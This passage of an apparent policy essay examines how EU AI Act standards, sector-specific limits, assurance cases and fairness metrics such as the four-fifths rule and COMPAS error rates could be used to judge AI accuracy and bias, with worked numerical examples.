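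The JRC also wanted the horizontal layer to be concrete. Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and the JRC warned that a large number of abstract requirements would be highly counterproductive.

### What the standards bodies had produced by December 2026

Only one of the new standards has legal effect so far. EN 18286, published in July 2026, covers quality management, the procedures by which a provider organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act and as not specific to any sector. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act on quality management, but not on the accuracy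 of its models.

The table shows the progress of the main standards. Most of the dates for the drafts come from project listings by DIN, Germany's standards body, such as *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework*.

| Standard | Subject | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft dated May; German public enquiry ended on 11 November |
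| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Public enquiry began in March; publication expected in March 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft circulated in March; English draft dated November |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Registered as a separate project on 4 August |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Registered as a separate project on 4 August |

The standards closest to Article 15 are among the least settled. The committee had planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of prEN 18229, a framework for trustworthy AI. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the framework had separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, with transparency as Part 2. In August the committee registered accuracy as Part 4, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5. The computer vision draft, written before the change, still refers readers to Part 2 for robustness.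 The new numbers suggest that the committee was still deciding how to organise the subject three years after the Commission asked for standards, though they don't mean that it started again.

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the delay as one reason legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products regulated by other EU laws.

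To save time, the two bodies also decided to skip the final vote on some drafts if the public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. Providers may therefore build their evidence on a test method with a flaw that somebody has already pointed out. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

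### Do the drafts contain any limits?

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes a process for setting and updating the criteria, and annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind the criteria. A provider must therefore set a limit and document the reason for it, but two providers of triage tools could follow the standard and choose different limits.

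The computer vision draft defines about 40 metrics and methods. It rejects a universal metric, which it says would give "misleading or even meaningless results" because success in detecting objects differs from success in generating images. CEN's definitions of metrics such as calibration error and detection accuracy include formulas and reporting rules but no acceptance limits.

The draft's overlap threshold of 0.5 is part of the test method, not a limit that models must meet, and a model tested with it can still do badly. When a model draws a box around an object, testers have to decide whether the box is close enough to the correct one to count as a match. They divide the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover, and typically accept a match if the result is at least 0.5. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and one sits 3 pixels to the right of the other, the result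 is 70 ÷ 130, or 0.54, and the box counts. With a threshold of 0.6 it would not, and the model's score would fall.

The draft is also meant to give typical ranges of values for each task, for information only. Those ranges could become unofficial limits in sectors that have none of their own, since a buyer who sees that most models score between 0.7 and 0.8 will want a reason to accept 0.6. But a typical score shows only what current models achieve, which may not be good enough for a hospital.

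The declared scope of prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. In StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, this includes bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) "according to their specification of the AI system". This makes sense for a standard that applies across sectors, because an age difference that is a fault in a hiring tool may be correct in a medical one. But it also gives a large part in defining bias to the two organisations with the most to lose if bias is found.

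The horizontal layer is therefore developing roughly as the middle position recommends, but the sector layer is much less advanced. In July, Luxembourg's standards portal listed no clinical or rail profile among the committee's main projects, although committees in those sectors could write their own.

### When no sector has set a limit

Common methods alone do not stop a developer from choosing a limit it already meets. The developer of a triage tool could use the common method to measure a sensitivity of 86%, then set its acceptance limit at 85% and pass. Supporters of common minimums raise the same objection to frontier companies' policies.

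The developer would have to justify the 85%, however. The risk-management draft requires developers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art when they decide whether a system is fit for the market. If rival tools reach 96% on the same test, 85% is hard to defend. Common methods make the rivals' results comparable, so a lenient limit is easier to notice. This is the best reply to the objection, and I expect such comparisons to work reasonably well as a check in a crowded market with outside assessors.

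It works less well where the provider assesses itself and authorities check only after the product is on sale. It also fails if every tool on the market is poor, because a provider can then defend its own tool as no worse than its competitors'. Some frontier companies make this kind of comparison when they measure their models' risk against that of rival models.

Bisconti and Galisai propose releasing the system in stages when nobody yet knows the right limit. A hospital might first run the tool in one department, with radiologists still reading every scan promptly, and extend it only if it misses few bleeds. This limits the harm if the first limit is wrong and provides data for setting a better one. Somebody must still decide how many missed bleeds should stop the rollout, but fewer patients are at risk when they do.

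A sector won't always set a reference value, even given time. Medicine has regulated its products for decades, yet ISO 14971, the general risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the level. More specific standards and regulators' decisions fill some of the gap. Hiring and education have fewer such standards and decisions to draw on, so their profiles may take longer or end up without limits.

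Machinery shows how a gap can open between common rules and sector rules. The 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties also moved the main technical requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to the EU's Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *The European Trade Union Confederation’s position on the adoption of the Omnibus* (2026) reports. In principle this gives the sector control of its own rules, but the Commission has until August 2028 to write them, a delay that Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* calls "a two-year limbo". Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but the article argues that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Bisconti and Galisai worry about a similar gap in enforcement, with the sector's authority and the digital authority each assuming that the other is checking.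 They recommend training each to understand the other's part of the evidence.

### Models that belong to no sector

A general-purpose model can both summarise patients' notes and plan train maintenance, so it has no obvious sector profile. The usual answer is to set limits for the product rather than the model inside it. The JRC expected the standards for high-risk systems to cover systems that contain general-purpose models. A company that sold a triage tool built on a chatbot would have to test the whole tool and meet the clinical limits, whatever else the underlying model can do.

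This works if somebody has declared the use. The risk-management draft defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A nurse who pastes symptoms into an ordinary chatbot to decide which patient to see first is using a product that nobody has tested for triage. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it is hard to see how a chatbot's developer could test it against the limits for every profession that might use it.

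A hospital that officially adopted the chatbot for triage might count as the provider in some circumstances. It would then have to produce evidence about a model whose training data it has never seen. The developer might also update the model and change its sensitivity overnight. Bisconti and Galisai would require a rule, written in advance, that specifies which changes trigger a new evaluation, but the hospital can apply it only if the developer reports the change.

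Some dangers come from the model itself, not from any product built on it. A limit on a model's sensitivity in head scans does not address the risk that it could help criminals break into corporate networks. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It instead refers developers to a Code of Practice, which, as European Parliament Research points out, cannot give a presumption of conformity.

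The layered model could be extended to cover these dangers. Bisconti and Galisai allow for profiles based on an application as well as a sector, so a standards body could write one for cyber attacks, with common tests and an acceptance limit. But that limit would apply to every developer of a sufficiently capable model, whatever sector its customers are in, so for these dangers the middle position amounts to a common minimum.

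## The case for judging each system on its own evidence

A nurse who asks a chatbot which patient to see first may follow its advice, ignore it, or check it only when the ward is quiet. The patient's safety depends on what the nurse does, and testing the chatbot alone can't show what that will be. Supporters of the third position, who want no standard score, think the safety of most AI systems depends to some degree on how people use them.

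### What a score leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make this argument about fairness in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, so calling a piece of software fair on its own is a category error. Most attempts to define fairness for software describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore its surroundings, as computer scientists do to simplify a problem.

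Their main example is the risk score that many American judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A vendor might guarantee that, if the court uses its thresholds, treatment will differ by race by no more than a certain percentage. But judges do not follow the scores consistently. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 20 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 White defendants. Judges follow all of those recommendations but also detain 10 of the other 80 Black defendants and 2 of the other 80 White defendants. The court then detains 30% of Black defendants and 22% of White defendants, although the tool recommended detaining the same share of each group.

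A tool can also change the setting it enters. Some judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. At sentencing, a score that predicts reoffending can lead courts to think more about locking up dangerous people and less about rehabilitation, which has no score. Officials might buy a tool to let more people out of jail, and after a local election their successors might use it to keep people in, even though its test results would be the same.

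Selbst and his colleagues point out that under the four-fifths rule in American hiring, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 only begins a legal argument. The employer can reply that its test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can answer that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less. A standard that made 0.8 the pass mark would leave out the employer's justification and the applicant's answer.

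This is a strong argument against applying a limit to a model by itself, but a weaker one against measurement. Anyone can compare the court's detention rates using the same arithmetic that the vendor applied to its recommendations. Selbst and colleagues themselves advise designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge, in the system they analyse. The argument is also weaker for dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with cyber attacks.

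### The values behind a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat fairness as what social scientists call a construct, an abstract property that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Anyone measuring fairness must operationalise it by choosing observable quantities to represent it and specifying how these relate to it. Even measuring height requires some choices, such as whether to count shoes and whether standing height matters for someone who uses a wheelchair.

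A bad choice of what to predict can do a lot of damage without lowering a model's accuracy. American health systems have used models to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Many of these models used the predicted cost of a patient's future care as a measure of need. But Black patients had cost less than White patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Making the cost predictions more accurate, by any amount, would not have fixed this.

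The fault was poor construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures the property it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree that people must support with reasoning. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives an example of the same problem in hiring. An employer that uses past salary to measure "employee quality" will underrate good workers whom previous employers underpaid.

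Fairness is harder to measure than need because people also disagree about what it is. Some fairness metrics conflict with each other, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that a dispute about which to use is really a dispute about values. When experts argue about this in mathematical terms, the people the system affects can't easily take part. A committee that writes one metric into a standard settles the dispute for everyone who has to follow the standard.

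Jacobs and Wallach ask whoever measures fairness to make clear which idea of fairness the metric represents, not to stop measuring it. A standards body could do that as easily as a hospital could. This would make the value choice explicit, although people could still object that the standards body had no right to make it. An assessor who judges one system at a time also makes value choices, and can hide them in prose as easily as in a metric.

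### Fixing methods too early

Selbst and his co-authors also worry about settling on a definition of fairness too early. They borrow the term "closure" from the history of technology for the moment when people treat a problem as solved and stop considering alternatives. The winning design is often the one that powerful companies backed, and the electric refrigerator is one of their examples. If computer scientists agree on a mathematical definition of fairness, others may assume that any system that satisfies it is fair.

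Energy and transport companies used to show that they were safe by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that the rules did not encourage companies to think about the safety of their systems as a whole. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect similar trouble if regulators write detailed rules for frontier models now. The rules could quickly go out of date, and developers would have little reason to invent better safeguards than those listed in the rules.

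This objection is weaker for more mature methods. The four-fifths rule is nearly fifty years old, so the impact ratio is not premature, whatever its other faults. Waiting also has a drawback, because it leaves developers choosing their own tests.

### How an assurance case works

The usual alternative to a standard score is an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property in a particular setting. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. The author makes a top claim, divides it into sub-claims, gives evidence for each one and explains why the evidence is good enough. The author should also record any doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial case for a coding agent that lists these doubts, called "defeaters", alongside the claims they could undo.

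British regulators have long used assurance cases for nuclear power and railways. The National Health Service requires them for health IT systems, according to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020). *Ethics in conversation* (2023) describes an ethics assurance case for AI voice agents that talk to patients.

Here is a short, invented case for a medical triage chatbot. A clinic wants the chatbot to question patients online and flag emergencies. A nurse phones the flagged patients at once and reads the other transcripts within 30 minutes. The top claim is that the chatbot is safe enough to sort adult patients at this clinic under these conditions. The clinic has decided that "safe enough" means no more than 1% of emergencies get past both the chatbot and the nurse.

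| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recognises most emergencies | It flagged 388 of 400 past emergencies (97%) | Nurses wrote the descriptions, and patients may be less clear |
| Nurses catch most of those it misses | In a drill, nurses caught 9 of 12 missed emergencies that testers had planted | The nurses knew about the drill |
| It works for patients who write little English | It flagged 91 of 100 emergencies that testers had rewritten in simple English | These patients may write differently from the testers |
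| It stays safe after updates | The vendor must give notice of updates, and the clinic then repeats the tests | The vendor may not count a small change as an update |

The chatbot misses 3% of emergencies and the nurses miss a quarter of those, so about 0.75% get past both. That meets the clinic's limit, but for patients who write little English, the chatbot misses 9% and the nurses miss a quarter of those, so 2.25% get past both. The clinic could send these patients straight to a nurse with an interpreter and narrow the top claim to the patients who still use the chatbot.

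Suppose a rival chatbot flags 99% of emergencies, but explains its advice so persuasively that nurses stop reading the transcripts carefully and catch only 2 of the 12 planted cases. The chatbot and nurses together would miss about 0.83% of emergencies, slightly more than with the first chatbot. A common minimum of 98% sensitivity would have admitted the second chatbot and excluded the first, although the first works slightly better at this clinic.

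A good reviewer would not accept the 0.75% figure yet. With only 12 planted cases, the nurses' true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 45%, in which case 1.65% of emergencies would get past both the chatbot and the nurses. The reviewer should ask for more drills, which would be a better use of time than testing the chatbot on another 400 transcripts.

Judging each system on its own evidence still requires an acceptance limit, but the limit applies to the harm in the system's setting rather than to the model's score. Someone at the clinic chose the 1% limit, and the method can't show whether that was right. Buhl and her co-authors also need a limit in their sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, where they define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

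Specialists from older industries would add that a case should cover the whole life of a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for frontier AI that consist mainly of tests on a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument. The clinic's case has this weakness because it includes nothing about how the vendor trained the chatbot.

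### A milder version in Australia

An organisation can also choose its own metrics and limits. Pilot guidance on AI in government from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommended that each agency consult the people a system would affect, then write down its own definition of fairness and the reasons for it. Each agency was to choose metrics that matched its definition and set "clear and measurable acceptance criteria". It also needed a plan to monitor the results and to fix the system or safely stop using it if it missed the criteria. Any definition had to comply with anti-discrimination law.

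The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) has since replaced the pilot. Under New York City's rule on hiring tools, employers publish comparable ratios without having to decide which ratio is too low, whereas an Australian agency that followed the pilot would have had to decide. But two agencies with the same hiring tool could have chosen different metrics and limits, and an applicant could not have told which agency was stricter.

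### A trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for outside assessors to use on many kinds of AI system. Assessors interview people in every role, from the managers who set the goals to the communities the system affects, and collect data, code and documentation. They then grade each stage of the system's life on a four-level scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate grades for how the team worked and for the results.

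The researchers tried the procedure on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people at a private firm about a retired tool for tagging business documents, and seven people at a public agency that was testing a tool to help allocate housing assistance.

An accuracy score would not have revealed the problems in these projects. The document tool existed largely because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although they had little evidence that it was feasible. In one of the projects, the team had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". One of the housing tool's users wanted to know how it affected people further down the line and had no way to find out.

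But the practitioners, who already assess systems one at a time, also complained that they had too few common standards. The people in the pilots, and six experts from finance, car making and a non-profit, described their organisations' checks as internal, improvised and different for each use. One expert liked the procedure because it promoted "a mutual understanding of what good looks like".

The study gives only early evidence that the procedure works. The researchers tested their own design, and the experts judged it mostly from a ten-minute presentation. The team did not collect the systems' data or performance results in the pilots, so it hardly tested the half of the method that grades outcomes. A university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

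A common grading scale may also suit some organisations badly. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about generative AI in software work and concluded that the same level on a scale can be healthy in one organisation and harmful in another. For instance, giving AI agents wide authority is riskier for a company that can't trace what the agents did. Bosch and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

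### Disagreement, comparison and independence

Two assessors may read the same case and reach different conclusions. Three of the six experts in the study by Kim and colleagues expected mistakes from assessors' differing skills, inconsistent judgements or missing information, and one thought such mistakes could be "quite severe" for risky systems. A written case at least helps assessors find where they disagree. Reviewers of the clinic's case, for example, could agree about the 97% and disagree only about the drill. But locating the disagreement doesn't show them who is right, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

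Comparing systems is a more serious difficulty. A clinic choosing between two chatbots might receive two long documents that differ in scope and use different tests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's. They propose standard templates and a registry where oversight bodies could compare approved safety cases. A triage template could require every vendor to cover missed emergencies, human review and updates, and to measure missed emergencies in the same way.

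Templates for safety cases would bring this position close to the middle one, leaving only the question of whether a sector or the reviewer should set the limit on missed emergencies. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into fixed rules, because a case should change with the system and its setting. They also found a published example that gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyber attacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Developers who used it as a template would copy the gap. Yet Feakins and colleagues count the lack of agreed safety requirements among the biggest obstacles to safety cases for frontier AI. Carmakers can start from an international standard, ISO 26262, but AI developers have no equivalent.

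The developer usually writes the case and has an incentive to make it favourable. The chatbot's vendor could choose the 400 test cases and leave out the most awkward doubts. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its author already decided. Buhl and colleagues propose that reviewers assume a system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, and that an independent reviewer examine the case before anyone decides on it. Lee and colleagues want government bodies or accredited outsiders to check that the evidence is authentic and complete.

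Independent challenge is probably the best safeguard, but companies may not volunteer for it. One of the experts Kim and her co-authors interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. If that attitude is common, outside review will have to be compulsory.

Somebody will also have to pay to assess each system. Buhl and her co-authors think safety cases are most worthwhile when the risk is high, good rules are hard to write and only a few developers have to comply. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, but hiring software does not, because a great many employers use it. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that manual evaluation is already a bottleneck. A small employer that buys a cheap hiring tool is unlikely to commission a full assurance case,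 or to have anyone on staff who could judge one.

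## Can one fairness measure and one limit suit different systems?

A small employer that cannot afford an assurance case could still compute one fairness ratio and compare it with one limit. If the same ratio and limit worked for courts and hospitals, the argument for common minimums would be much stronger. But fairness between two groups can reasonably be measured in several ways, and most tools cannot treat the groups equally by every measure.

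### What the measures count

American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, denied this. Both sides had accurate figures, but they used different measures of fairness.

For a tool that flags some defendants as high-risk, the main measures are:

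- **Impact ratio:** the ratio used in hiring, with the share of each group flagged in place of the share selected.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.
- **Predictive value (PPV):** the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

ProPublica compared errors and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk label. Black defendants who did reoffend were only about half as likely as White ones to have a low-risk label. Northpointe compared predictive values and found that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to confirm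 both findings. She also showed that, given the data, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable if the label was about equally reliable for both groups.

### Why equal treatment on two measures can rule out a third

The reason is that the measures are tied together by the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p. Then pN people will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Another (1 − p)N people will not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of those. By the definition of predictive value, the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV. So:

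(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%.

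| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

People the tool flags are equally likely to offend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future offenders in each. But among people who would not offend, it is four times as likely to flag a member of group A as a member of group B. The impact ratio also shows a disparity, because the tool flags half of group A and a fifth of group B.

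A developer could equalise the false positive rates only by giving up one of the other equalities. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80%, the tool would have to flag only 100 of the group's 500 future offenders, instead of 400. If it still flagged 400 of them but wrongly flagged only 25 people, its flags would be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

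In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the identity makes the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which raises the last factor.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for tools that give probabilities. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, scores can't be calibrated within each group while also giving reoffenders the same average score in every group, and likewise for people who don't reoffend. The proof covers any way of assigning scores,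 so a court can't avoid the problem by replacing the software with a person.

The base rates may also be misleading, because data on reoffending usually record new arrests rather than new crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and no fairness measure computed from the same records can show how much.

### Choosing a measure for a use

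Which inequality matters most depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. Suppose a judge sentences flagged defendants to 12 months and everyone else to 2. Chouldechova calculates that, among people who would not have reoffended, the gap between the groups' average sentences is the 10-month difference multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. That second gap is 0.15 in the example above, so people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an extra month and a half on average.

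The US federal courts use another risk score, the PCRA, to direct efforts to stop people reoffending. Being flagged can benefit a person. When it does, the people with grounds for complaint are those who needed help and didn't get it, so the false negative rate matters more.

Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a sensible aim in hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. They make even less sense for many medical tests. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a tool that sent equal shares of women and men for a scan would either miss many women with cancer or scan many men unnecessarily. In face recognition, testers usually compare error rates between groups, because no one is being shortlisted.

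Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* defines five common measures, mentions more than twenty others, and concludes that the right one depends on the context, the field and the values at stake. It would leave the choice to the system's designers, preferably after they consult users and other stakeholders.

### The four-fifths rule

People who agree on a measure still need a limit, and the best known is the American four-fifths rule. Its legal basis is the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a pass on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither was significantly related to doing the work, and both shut out more Black applicants than White ones. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination,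 also covers what lawyers call disparate impact, meaning practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

*Griggs* did not specify how large a disparity had to be. The limit of 0.8 came seven years later, in the Uniform Guidelines. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that a statistical gap was not enough by itself and that workers had to identify the practice that caused it. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 without including 0.8 or any other numerical limit.

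The limit works badly when somebody applies it mechanically. The table compares two employers.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Group B selected | 9 of 20 (45%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Result against 0.8 | Fails | Passes |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.41 to 1.37 | 0.77 to 0.90 |

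The small employer fails, but its gap could easily be due to chance. If it had picked 21 of its 40 applicants by lottery, a split of 12 to 9 or wider would have appeared 53% of the time. The large employer passes, although chance would produce a gap as large as its own less than once in 100,000 times.

The Guidelines allow for this by letting agencies disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, and act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant.

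However, a significance test can't replace the limit. A tool that screens a million applicants from each group and selects 60.0% of one and 59.8% of the other has a statistically significant gap that hardly anyone would care about. AI tools often work at that scale, so a standard needs both a test for chance and a judgement about how large a gap matters.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to look for fraud, and the model clears 98% of one group and 90% of another. The impact ratio for clearance is 0.92, which passes the 0.8 limit designed for hiring. But the model flags 10% of the second group and 2% of the first, so members of the second group are five times as likely to face an investigation.

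### The rule's legal standing

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law behind the rule. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to drop disparate impact from their civil rights enforcement.

The legal opinion that followed in June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, contains a serious argument against numerical limits on selection rates. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. To avoid the risk of a disparate-impact claim, the city threw out the results because of the candidates' race, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination. The Office of Legal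 Counsel thinks the threat of disparate-impact claims puts other employers under the same pressure. It would allow liability only where a disparity points to likely intentional discrimination, and it would presume that aptitude tests and other selection procedures are related to the job. An automated hiring tool would probably benefit from the same presumption.

Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, takes the opposite view. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that she denounced the agency's retreat and pointed to the growing use of AI in employment decisions and the biases such tools can contain. A model can disadvantage a group unintentionally, so a legal test for intent is likely to miss much of the problem.

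The statute has not changed. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion does not have the force of law and employers can still be liable. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can bring cases, and some states and cities are adding their own requirements, including bias audits such as New York City's. The 0.8 was never a binding federal limit, since the EEOC (2026) acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

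The EEOC has sent its rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the agency's published timetable puts the change in January 2027. Employers would also lose guidance on how to show that a test is related to the job. Courts have long accepted the method in the Guidelines, but National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes whether they will continue to do so as an open question.

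Proposed changes to recordkeeping may matter more for measurement than the loss of the 0.8 limit. The EEOC plans to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow an analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. In July it also voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Nobody can compute an employer's impact ratio without a record of who applied, even if someone proposes a better limit than 0.8.

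### A common statistic without a limit

European equality law has never set a fixed threshold like 0.8. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that this is deliberate. How serious a disparity is depends on the kind of harm, whether it falls on a minority, and whether it reflects a wider injustice in the country concerned. Judges also decide case by case which groups to compare and what evidence to admit. Wachter and her co-authors call this approach "contextual equality" and consider it a strength of the law. They think it may make fully automated fairness testing impossible in Europe.

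They acknowledge that courts have rarely used statistical tests, that the tests used have been contradictory, and that protection varies across Europe. The approach also relied on people noticing that something was wrong, as a woman might when her manager makes sexist remarks. She will probably never find out if a model has ranked her application too low. If the law specifies no measure, developers can design their tests around whichever one suits them.

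Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave the courts to interpret it. The statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are similar in some relevant respect. Here is an invented example for an employer that hires for two kinds of job.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Women's share of hires | Women's share of rejections |
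|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 | 80% | 80% |
| Warehouse | 240 of 400 | 60 of 100 | 20% | 20% |
| Both together | 260 of 500 | 140 of 500 | 35% | 60% |

Pooling the jobs creates a disparity here, although pooling hid one in the pymetrics data. Across all the jobs, women make up 60% of the rejections but only 35% of the hires, a disparity of 25 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.54. Within each job the disparity is zero. Women did worse overall because most of them applied for the finance jobs, which were harder to get.

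The calculation is the same for everyone, but somebody has to decide whether it is fair to condition on the type of job. If women chose finance freely, it probably is. If the employer showed its warehouse adverts mainly to men, conditioning on the job would hide the discrimination. An employer that could condition on enough characteristics, such as past salary or gaps in employment, could make almost any disparity disappear. A standard could reduce this risk by requiring results both with and without each condition, and a judge could then ask the employer to justify the difference.

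This is close to what supporters of common methods want, except that a court rather than a sector sets the limit. It suits lawsuits better than product approval, because a developer needs to know before launch whether its tool is acceptable, and a court may not rule until years later. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that judges, like computer scientists, tend to leave their moral assumptions unstated.

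### Metrics with faults of their own

Fairness may have the most developed metrics of any property on the EU's list for trustworthy AI, but some of them don't work properly. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their tests of metrics for recommender systems, the software that suggests products, articles or job adverts. That field uses more than 30 fairness metrics, and some produce no score for certain inputs because the formula divides by zero. The same can happen with simpler measures. If a tool flags nobody in a group, its positive predictive value (the share of its flags that are correct) can't be calculated for that group.

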